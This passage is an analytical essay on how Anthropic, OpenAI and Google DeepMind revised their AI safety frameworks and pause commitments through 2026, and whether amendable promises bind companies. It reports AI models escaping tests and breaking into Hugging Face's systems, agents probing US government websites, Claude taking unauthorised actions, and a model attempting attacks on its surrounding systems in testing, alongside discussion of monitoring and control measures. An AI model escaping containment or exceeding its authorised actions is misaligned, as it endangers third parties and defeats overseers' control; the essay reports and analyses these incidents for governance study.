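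The revision took effect on 8 July, and the outside review of the August report considered Anthropic's models as they stood a week later, on 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

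If the edit helped Anthropic avoid the threshold, it did so only briefly. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models and pace of progress it expected, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the earlier one is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

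Under version 2.2, if a model could dramatically accelerate AI development, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to resist theft by states, and would have had to stop if it could not provide that security. Version 3.4 lists similar security in the industry column. Anthropic's own list consists of ambitious security research, close monitoring of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and outside review. The old rule depended on what a particular model could do, so it might not have applied in November at all. The new threshold gives an earlier warning but requires far less once Anthropic crosses it.

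### OpenAI's frameworks of 2023 and 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. Each model received one score without safeguards and another with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could continue developing one only if that score was high or lower.

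The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has only two levels, High and Critical. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks before OpenAI releases a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

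OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as setting stronger requirements for what counts as minimising risk. The new version gave more detail on how the company should judge safeguards, but it also replaced a limit on the remaining risk with a judgement about whether that risk was small enough. OpenAI's staff also had to use judgement to score a model under the old system, but an outsider could have asked for the score and compared it with the rule.

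OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and instead addressed it through its usage policies and other rules. Its safety framework could therefore no longer lead to a halt over a model that was dangerously good at manipulating people.

Under the new framework's escape clause, OpenAI might lower its requirements if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, judge that its adjustment would not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions were tighter than those in Anthropic's 2024 footnote, which did not require Anthropic to remain more protective than the other developer. Two companies could still lower their standards in turn, with each remaining slightly more protective than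 the least protective developer.

### The changes announced in August 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then found early evidence that Astra, a model in development, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule this out.

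OpenAI said on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and that it would "evolve" the document. Press reports, including Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), called this a rewrite. The announcement described new practices more than new rules. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involves tools, for models at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within another 30 minutes.

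This is a substantial strengthening, and OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It was clearly needed, since Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. But OpenAI described these measures in a statement and did not update its 2025 framework, which sets out when to stop.

OpenAI and the Financial Times also disagreed about who applies the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that its research leaders on cyber, biological and chemical risks and on self-improving AI all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw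 its report.

In both accounts, senior people in different teams now handle different dangers, but the accounts differ on whether this still amounts to a team. The arrangement could work well, since specialists may understand their own field better. But a model's abilities can be dangerous in combination, and somebody has to notice that. Going by OpenAI's reply, this appears to be Jain's job.

### Astra at the Critical threshold

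OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

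Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra did far better than its predecessor on this test and found two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a protected browser and ran commands on the computer itself, and it took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

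In the same document, OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

The 2023 framework defined Critical the same way but set a much harder test for release. OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards lowered Astra's score two levels, to medium. In an evaluation of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals. Further filters and monitoring should reduce the share that succeeds in practice. It is debatable whether the result would have counted as medium, but a company applying that ceiling strictly would probably have had to delay the release.

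The old ceiling is also hard to reconcile with how OpenAI released the model. Approved testers, and later customers of the Daybreak Blue programme, get advanced cyber abilities that ordinary users don't. OpenAI could reply that choosing trustworthy users is itself a safeguard, and defenders do need powerful tools to find flaws before attackers do. But that safeguard only screens the users, and the model they get keeps its dangerous abilities.

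The release is easier to defend under the 2025 text. That framework required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, in development and on release, and OpenAI concluded that it had them. It held back parts of Astra's training until it had added stronger protections. It also tested whether the model would attack the surrounding systems when given a very difficult task. Astra never tried to, while its predecessor, without its normal safeguards, tried in 56% of the tests. OpenAI did not use its escape clause or argue that a rival had already released something as dangerous.

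The 2025 framework did not specify which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, and it required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI described the safeguards it considered necessary in the same post that announced that Astra had them. The standard may be right, but no one outside the company had a chance to examine it before OpenAI declared that its own product met it.

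Astra also seems to pass under the practices announced in August. OpenAI released it with monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, similar to what it uses internally. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards more fully, from sealed test environments during research to protection against misuse after release. A description of what a company does can reassure people, but the company can't break it as easily as it can break a rule like "do not release above medium". Over the three texts, OpenAI became more detailed about its safeguards and less definite about what would make it stop.

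### Google DeepMind's softer wording

Google DeepMind has used more tentative language from the start. It called the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, exploratory, and aimed to implement it fully by early 2025. The framework defined "Critical Capability Levels" for autonomy, biology, cybersecurity and AI research. If a model approached one of these levels before safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from reaching that level unprotected. The option to take other steps made this a looser commitment to pause than Anthropic's.

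The second version, in February 2025, was more precise but less firm. It recommended a security level for each threshold, which the first version had left unspecified. For misuse risks, developers had to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining danger was acceptable, and an internal governance body had to approve it before general release. Google DeepMind also dropped its separate threshold for autonomy and added an approach to models that might deceive their overseers.

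Google DeepMind now described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too. Its wording did not require a dangerous release by a rival or a public announcement, both of which OpenAI's escape clause would require two months later. In principle, Google DeepMind could decline to adopt a safeguard because competitors had not adopted it, without telling anyone.

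In September 2025 a third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, a similar risk, five months earlier. Google DeepMind also extended its safety cases to some large-scale internal uses of models, where a model that speeds up AI research could cause harm before any customer sees it. These changes widened the framework's scope, but the company still decided whether a safety case was good enough.

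### Which way the changes went

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened | Risk Reports, the Trust's power to request reviews, disclosure of redactions | Monitoring of training and internal use (2026) | Safety cases, manipulation threshold |
| Weakened | Test interval, protection against insiders, staff access to full reports | Ceiling on remaining risk, tracking of persuasion | Separate autonomy threshold |
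| Clarified | Meaning of doubled progress, freedom to pause | How to judge safeguards | Security level for each threshold |
| Made conditional | Duty to delay depends on a clear lead or careful rivals | Safeguards adjustable after a rival's dangerous release | Adoption may depend on other companies |

Some of these entries could go in another row. Anthropic's rewording of "doubled progress" clarified the term but also made the threshold harder to reach, so a critic could fairly list it as a weakening. OpenAI's ceiling on remaining risk was firm only if its staff scored models honestly.

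The last row is the most consistent. Between October 2024 and April 2025, all three companies wrote into their frameworks that a competitor's conduct could change their commitments, and Anthropic went further in 2026. The companies differ in what the public would learn if one of them relied on such a clause. OpenAI has promised to announce any adjustment. Anthropic has to explain its reasoning in a Risk Report and get approval from its board and the Trust if the argument about competitors plays a major role. Google DeepMind's 2025 wording contained no comparable procedure, so outsiders might have to infer from a safeguard's absence that the company had decided not to adopt it.

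## Whether a promise its maker can amend is binding at all

If a safety framework lets a company lower its safeguards because of what a rival does, a sceptic may doubt that the company promised anything. The sceptical argument takes three lines:

1. A commitment binds a company only if it constrains the company when keeping it is expensive.
2. A company that is free to amend a commitment will amend it when keeping it becomes expensive.
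3. So a commitment that its maker is free to amend never binds.

The argument applies to Wrenfield's privacy policy as much as to a pause commitment, and some close observers of the industry believe something similar. After Anthropic gave up its pause commitment in February 2026, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that, as far as he could recall, companies that promise an expensive safety measure "renege as soon as the bill comes due". He allowed one exception, Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google on the promise of an ethics board. According to Yudkowsky, Google did not keep that promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects this and many other reactions from inside and outside Anthropic.

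### Promises that matter before they become expensive

A promise can change what a company does long before it becomes hard to keep, though the sceptic is right that keeping an easy promise proves little. Anthropic built better filters against weapons requests partly because its policy made them a condition of launching a model. Anthropic also points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that the principles behind these documents helped inform laws in California and New York and the EU's codes of practice. Anthropic has an interest in this account, and legislators had other sources. If the account is even partly true, Anthropic's amendable promise helped create legal duties that the company has no power to change.

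A sceptic could accept all this and still say that Anthropic had a plan, not a commitment, because a published goal can motivate staff without binding anyone. That seems fair, and it means amendable promises can be useful even if the sceptic is right about what "binding" means.

### When companies amend and when they don't

The claim that a company will always amend an expensive promise is much weaker, because a single counterexample refutes it. In February 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than accept the Pentagon's terms, and lost the Pentagon's business.

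The record on pausing, though, supports the sceptic, because Anthropic rewrote its commitment to pause before it ever had to do so. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had predicted a substantial chance that the company's policy would at some point force it to pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, set up a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reports that by April 2026 it put the chance at about 0%.

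Amending a promise is also harder than the argument implies. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, said that staff were discussing something like version 3.0 by January 2025, thirteen months before it took effect. The company then had to get the change through its board and put up with headlines about abandoned safety pledges. A company will keep a burdensome promise as long as withdrawing it would be worse, so how well the promise binds depends largely on how hard it is to withdraw.

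### How a promise becomes credible

The economist Thomas Schelling considered this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to release his victim, but fears that the victim will identify him. The victim promises to stay silent, but the kidnapper can't believe him, because once the victim is free he will have every reason to talk. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to something shameful, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose him if he breaks his word. The victim gains his freedom by giving himself a reason to keep his promise. Similarly, Schelling argued that a company nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, even though no company wants to be sued.

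Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), showed that well-intentioned governments have the same difficulty. They called it time inconsistency. The best policy to announce today may not be the best one to carry out later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. For example, a government wants inventors to expect patent protection so that they will invent. Once an invention exists, however, the public would gain more if anyone could copy it, so the government is tempted to withdraw the patent. Inventors who expect this will invent less.

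Wrenfield is in the same position as the government. Before launch, a promise not to train on conversations attracts users. Two years later, those users have typed in their medical worries, so Wrenfield no longer needs the promise to attract them, and the archive of their conversations is valuable. Its managers may have meant the promise when they made it and learned nothing new since.

A company that changes a promise because of something it could not have foreseen has a better excuse than one that changes it because the promise has become hard to keep. Anthropic had reasons of both kinds. It had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher thresholds, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could build alone, and this didn't happen. But anyone could have predicted in 2023 that competitors might keep going while Anthropic paused.

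### What trust is worth

Trust can play the part of the victim's confession, if a company stands to lose enough of it. Suppose that Wrenfield could make a one-off gain, G, by secretly training on its archive. With probability p, the public finds out. Some users then leave, and Wrenfield loses an amount L every year from the following year onwards. Later losses matter less to Wrenfield than immediate ones, so it multiplies next year's loss by a discount factor, δ, the loss of the year after by δ², and so on. The total is δL + δ²L + δ³L + …, which equals δL/(1−δ). A Wrenfield that cares only about money will keep its promise if

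G ≤ pδL/(1−δ)

If L is $10 million and δ is 0.9, next year's loss counts as $9 million, the one after as $8.1 million, and the whole series as $90 million. If discovery is certain, Wrenfield will keep its promise unless breaking it brings in more than $90 million. If the chance of discovery is one in two, the limit falls to $45 million. With a gain of $60 million, Wrenfield will keep its promise only if the chance of discovery is at least two in three.

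| Situation | p | L ($ million a year) | δ | Largest gain Wrenfield would forgo ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is certain | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Discovery is as likely as not | 0.5 | 10 | 0.9 | 45 |
| Discovery is certain, but Wrenfield cares less about later years | 1 | 10 | 0.8 | 40 |
| Discovery is certain, but users forgive after three years | 1 | 10, for three years | 0.9 | 24 |

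On these assumptions, an amendable promise binds Wrenfield as long as G stays below $90 million, so the sceptic is wrong to say that such a promise never binds. As the archive grows, G may pass $90 million, so the same promise can bind Wrenfield one year and not the next, even if nobody changes the policy.

The calculation leaves out several factors. L depends on competitors, because users gain little by leaving over training if every other chatbot also trains by default. The calculation also treats Wrenfield as a single calculating person, when real companies contain people who would resign or leak, and some who would keep the promise at a loss because they believe in it. Finally, it counts only Wrenfield's losses, but most of the harm from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon would fall on people who never paid for a subscription. A company could therefore profit from breaking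 a safety promise that is worth far more to the world than G.

The discount factor, which is how much a company values future payoffs relative to present ones, may be the biggest worry for safety promises. A company that expects one model to determine which company leads the industry has little reason to care about its reputation five years later.

### The collective-action defence

Anthropic's main defence of the February rewrite is that pausing alone would have achieved little. AI companies may all prefer that everyone slow down, but each may lose by slowing down while the others continue. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company "felt that it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow development without regulators' involvement, according to Semafor's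 *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic said in its announcement that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others that the danger was high, and that politicians had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also said that some of the safeguards required at its higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve, and cited RAND's judgement that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old policy on paper by defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

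Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change inside Anthropic, went further and argued that firm commitments were a mistake from the beginning, because companies know too little about the future to choose them well and a bad one can force a company to do something that helps nobody. He also thought the old policy had put pressure on Anthropic's own assessments. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant halting the business, employees had a strong motive to conclude that it hadn't.

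Karnofsky's view of competitors is the central issue. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, both sides would be better off if both held back, so a promise of the form "I will if you will" can help. Karnofsky doubts that AI development is like this, because he believes some companies close behind would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, a unilateral pause gives an advantage to the least careful developers. If he is wrong about even a few of these companies, Anthropic gave up a bargaining position.

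The defence is a good argument against an unconditional pause, but it does less to explain why Anthropic encouraged people to expect one. Mowshowitz argues that a company whose commitment depends on other companies should say so clearly from the start, which would also give those companies more reason to join in. The earlier versions contained an exception for rivals' conduct, but he reads it as meant for emergencies, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic is willing to cross dangerous thresholds before its rivals do.

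### What people had relied on

Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. In one public exchange, a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated the conditions, not that they would never change.

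Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance at Cambridge, argued that Anthropic had gained from the impression that its commitments were firm. He said the company and its staff had used that impression to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and promote voluntary commitments while governments were considering stricter laws. Thomas agreed that the policy had played a role in recruitment, and said that many employees, himself included, had shown "pretty poor judgement" in presenting the commitments as more ironclad than they were. He disputed the charge about regulation, saying the idea had been to test such rules in companies so that lawmakers could adopt them later.

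Anyone who read the original policy could see that Anthropic might revise it, so people who relied on it would have trouble showing that their reliance was legally reasonable. Their moral complaint is stronger, because when an outsider raises the concern that the policy might be revised and an employee tells them to reread it, the company can't easily defend a later revision by pointing to the amendment clause.

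For some of them, it was the second disappointment. Ruben Bloom says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. When Anthropic pushed it anyway, the scaling policy became the new reason to trust the company.

### Whether the retreat spreads

Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic's retreat would leave other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety and embolden those who wanted to press on regardless. GovAI had a similar worry. Anthropic is badly placed to dismiss it, because its own strategy assumes that companies copy one another. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the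 Top". If good practices spread this way, a well-publicised retreat could spread too.

Competitors' actions since then don't fit the prediction neatly. OpenAI halted some of its training twice in the following months. But those halts came after its own models had broken out of tests, so they are weak evidence of how OpenAI interpreted Anthropic's rewrite.

Another complaint is that each revision makes the next one easier. Habryka raised it when Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, described the new policy as a search for the firm commitments with the most leverage. Habryka answered that a commitment isn't firm "if you are just playing around with different commitments". Thomas had used the word "committed" about a duty in the new policy, and Habryka suggested "intending" instead. In the Wrenfield example, users who have seen one promise changed will expect less of the next, so Wrenfield has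 less trust to lose by changing that one too.

### Whether honest revision beats a promise nobody would keep

Even the harshest critics mostly agreed that Anthropic was right to announce the change. Mowshowitz thanked the company for it and wrote that openly breaking a commitment now shows more integrity than silently breaking it later. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic should abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held to account.

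These positions are compatible, but they are in tension. Wrenfield stands to gain $60 million. Training silently, with an even chance of discovery, has an expected cost of $45 million in lost trust. Changing the policy openly makes discovery certain, so if users react just as angrily, it costs $90 million and Wrenfield will prefer to cheat. If users are milder towards companies that tell them the truth, and the yearly loss after an open change is only $4 million, openness costs $36 million and Wrenfield will revise its promise in public. However, it will also do so whenever the gain exceeds $36 million, so users get more honesty but weaker promises.

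The public therefore has to punish a secret breach more than an open revision, but still punish the open revision enough that promises mean something. A commenter on Mowshowitz's essay worried that people were criticising Anthropic more for breaking its safety promises than they criticised OpenAI for taking safety less seriously in the first place. If that is how reputations work, the safest course for a company is to promise very little.

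Comparing honest revision with a secret breach also leaves out the option of keeping the promise. Neither Anthropic's critics nor its defenders can prove whether it would have paused under the old policy. On balance, the early rewrite looks better than one made in the week a model crossed the policy's threshold, when Anthropic would have been judging its own model by a rule while changing that rule. The rewrite would have looked better still if employees had been as frank about the policy's limits in 2023 as they were in 2026.

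### How well companies keep voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on compliance. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies agreed to eight commitments drawn up with the Biden administration, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and helping people identify AI-generated content. The researchers turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on its public disclosures.

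OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, not that they found evidence of a breach. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so the scores for weight protection probably understate what they do. The overall average can overstate the effect of promises, because a company can earn marks for work it would have done anyway, such as testing a product before selling it. Secrecy alone could explain the low score on security, though a sceptic would also expect a low score because strong security is expensive and outsiders can rarely check it.

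Newer evidence is patchier, but one recent promise has held so far. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees. Johnson reported that by the end of November the company had begun to do so, with evaluators including METR, SecureBio and Accenture. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding was awkward for a company under pressure to slow down, although its investors may have welcomed it. Two months is too short to show how Anthropic will respond when an evaluator finds something worse.

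### OpenAI's pauses

The pause commitments were weaker by summer 2026 than in 2023, but the two leading companies then began to pause.

On 18 August, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

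OpenAI's framework may have had some influence, since it requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model. But OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and the framework did not clearly require a pause for the other models. The attack on Hugging Face would have been reason enough to stop and look at its security.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai covered the reaction to OpenAI's two-week pause in frontier model training in 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he still expected new models soon, but that the pause would affect later releases. Some work had already resumed. Readers asked how outsiders could check that the security work had been done, and one suggested that other laboratories might start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI's investors were reportedly disappointed that its revenue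 had grown by only 18% in a quarter, which makes it more likely that the pause hurt the company.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Hours later, it paused the training of its latest models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and said it expected to "hit pause" again in future. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient, and agents had escaped from a test environment again the weekend before.

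OpenAI was short of computing power that month. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan because customers were using Astra so heavily. A company in that position may lose less than usual by pausing a training run, if it can use the same computers to serve customers. This makes it harder to judge how much OpenAI gave up by pausing, though it does not show that the pause was insincere.

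### What Anthropic delayed in November

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions during tests, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its normal work.

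On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a longer delay, and news reports differed on what Anthropic was delaying. CNN described a pause in general release (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), and Johnson also reported a six-week delay to a release. Axios described a training delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Fortune mentioned both (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

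The delay Amodei describes in his essay applies to training. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he writes that Anthropic had moved "the pretraining of our next model" from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.

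The confusion arose because the essay also describes two other delays, in passages that Johnson quotes. Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. It had also limited its own staff's use of another model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei doesn't say that either delay lasted six weeks.

No published rule clearly required the training delay. Anthropic's current policy has two conditions for delay, a clear lead or uniformly careful competitors. Amodei invoked neither, and he wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than the company had at the time.

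Nine months after Kaplan said that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training, the company put off a training run on its own. This is awkward for both sides of the February debate. Anthropic could answer that a short delay is different from an open-ended stop, and that the new policy left it free to choose a delay. Critics who thought the company would never again slow down without a rule have to explain why it did.

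In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused "for an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly". Whether the six-week delay qualifies depends on how costly it was.

### What the delay cost

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect on safety is small. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he suspects this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the six weeks, so the run can use better methods when it starts.

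Lifland expects more from another measure in the essay. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. He estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These forecasts come from a model of events that have not happened, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, the comparison suggests that the most publicized measure would cause less delay than this one, which few people noticed.

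Both men could be right, since a product that reaches customers six weeks late can lose sales even if the research has barely slowed.

Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day. The rise does not prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing. Nolan reported that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI. These rumours may have moved the price more than the essay did.

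The staff transfers were probably the bigger sacrifice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Transfers on that scale are also hard to fake, because so many people would know.

The delay itself is harder to confirm. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been about to move to later stages of training anyway, which would make the pause part of its normal cycle. Another commenter replied that an employee would expose such a trick. The outside evaluators could also check, if their access extends to training schedules.

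### What restraint says about the next decision

A company that has accepted a cost for safety once is more likely to do so again than one that never has. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing such decisions, including holding back its Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control. A chief executive defending his company will naturally leave out the times it chose the money. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes leave it little choice.

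Circumstances favoured restraint in late 2026. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. In September, Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic appeared to be competing over which took safety more seriously, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its offices. A company that pauses under these conditions gains goodwill, and it loses less ground than usual because its main competitor has been pausing too. It might decide differently if the public lost interest or a competitor pulled ahead.

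The two companies' pauses also support different predictions. OpenAI has shown that it will stop training after an incident, but the second escape suggests that it judged poorly when to resume. Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes delay without an incident, which is rarer, though it has done so for only a few weeks.

Neither company has given up its freedom to decide. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for laboratories to act collectively and for governments to support this by changing the laboratories' incentives. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He does not say what would convince him of this, so outsiders could not tell whether the condition for stopping had been met.

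Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought that Amodei would fake a pause only if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) were just months away, because an earlier deception would sacrifice trust for very little gain. This is the discount factor again, and it suggests that good behaviour now is weakest as evidence of how a company will behave when superintelligence is near, which is when good behaviour would matter most.

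An earlier, smaller test will come in January, because Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then. If Anthropic extends it while competitors are training at full speed, outsiders will learn more from the extension than they did from the first six weeks.

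## Ways to make a promise harder to withdraw

No published rule required Anthropic to delay its training run, so none would stop it from ending the delay early. A company that wants outsiders to rely on a promise has to give up some of its freedom to withdraw it. The company can make sure people notice when it changes the promise, let others approve or check what it does, or accept a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it.

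### Public records of changes

A version history lets anyone see that a promise has changed, though it doesn't prevent the change. Anthropic lists every version of its scaling policy on one web page, with the date each took effect. By the end of May 2026, the page had marked-up comparisons with the previous text for four of the seven revisions. There were none for version 2.0, which widened the exception for rivals' conduct, or version 3.0, which removed the pause commitment. Readers had to find the largest changes themselves or trust the company's summary. Marking up a complete rewrite may not be much use, though, since nearly every line would be coloured.

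Publishing each version also lets readers point out problems in it. Anthropic made both main changes in version 3.1 after readers of version 3.0 told it some wording was unclear.

Outside archives help because the company cannot edit them. Wheeler wrote up Anthropic's new training terms for Open Terms Archive the day after the company announced them. Her entry also records that the update added device location to the data Anthropic collects automatically, a change unrelated to training that a user reading only the headlines would have missed. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, runs a dashboard called Watchtower, where it logs changes to safety policies and what it considers violations of them.

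Only readers enforce a promise at this level, so a company that changes one risks only its reputation. An archive also cannot record a private contract that waives a public rule.

### Approval inside the company

A company can require more people to agree before it changes a promise. Anthropic's board decides on amendments to the company's scaling policy. The board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust but does not need the Trust's consent.

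The Trust has more power over how Anthropic applies the policy, because it approves some Risk Reports and has a say over outside reviews. The company must also brief it regularly. But Anthropic gave the Trust its powers over reviews by amending the policy, and the board could remove them by amending it again.

Employees can report a decision even though they cannot block it. According to GovAI, Anthropic's staff can flag possible violations anonymously, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedural commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and gave employees a way to ask informally about a possible violation, so someone who isn't sure whether a late test breaks the policy can now raise it without making an accusation.

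These arrangements slow a company down, but they don't give anyone outside it a say. Version 3.0 took over a year to get through Anthropic's arrangements.

OpenAI has an internal committee that may be harder to abolish. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed a binding agreement with the company when he cleared its restructuring in 2025. The agreement required the committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. If the summary is accurate, OpenAI cannot drop the committee without the state's approval, much as a company under an FTC consent order cannot rewrite the order. The agreement did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face the following July.

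### Outside evaluators

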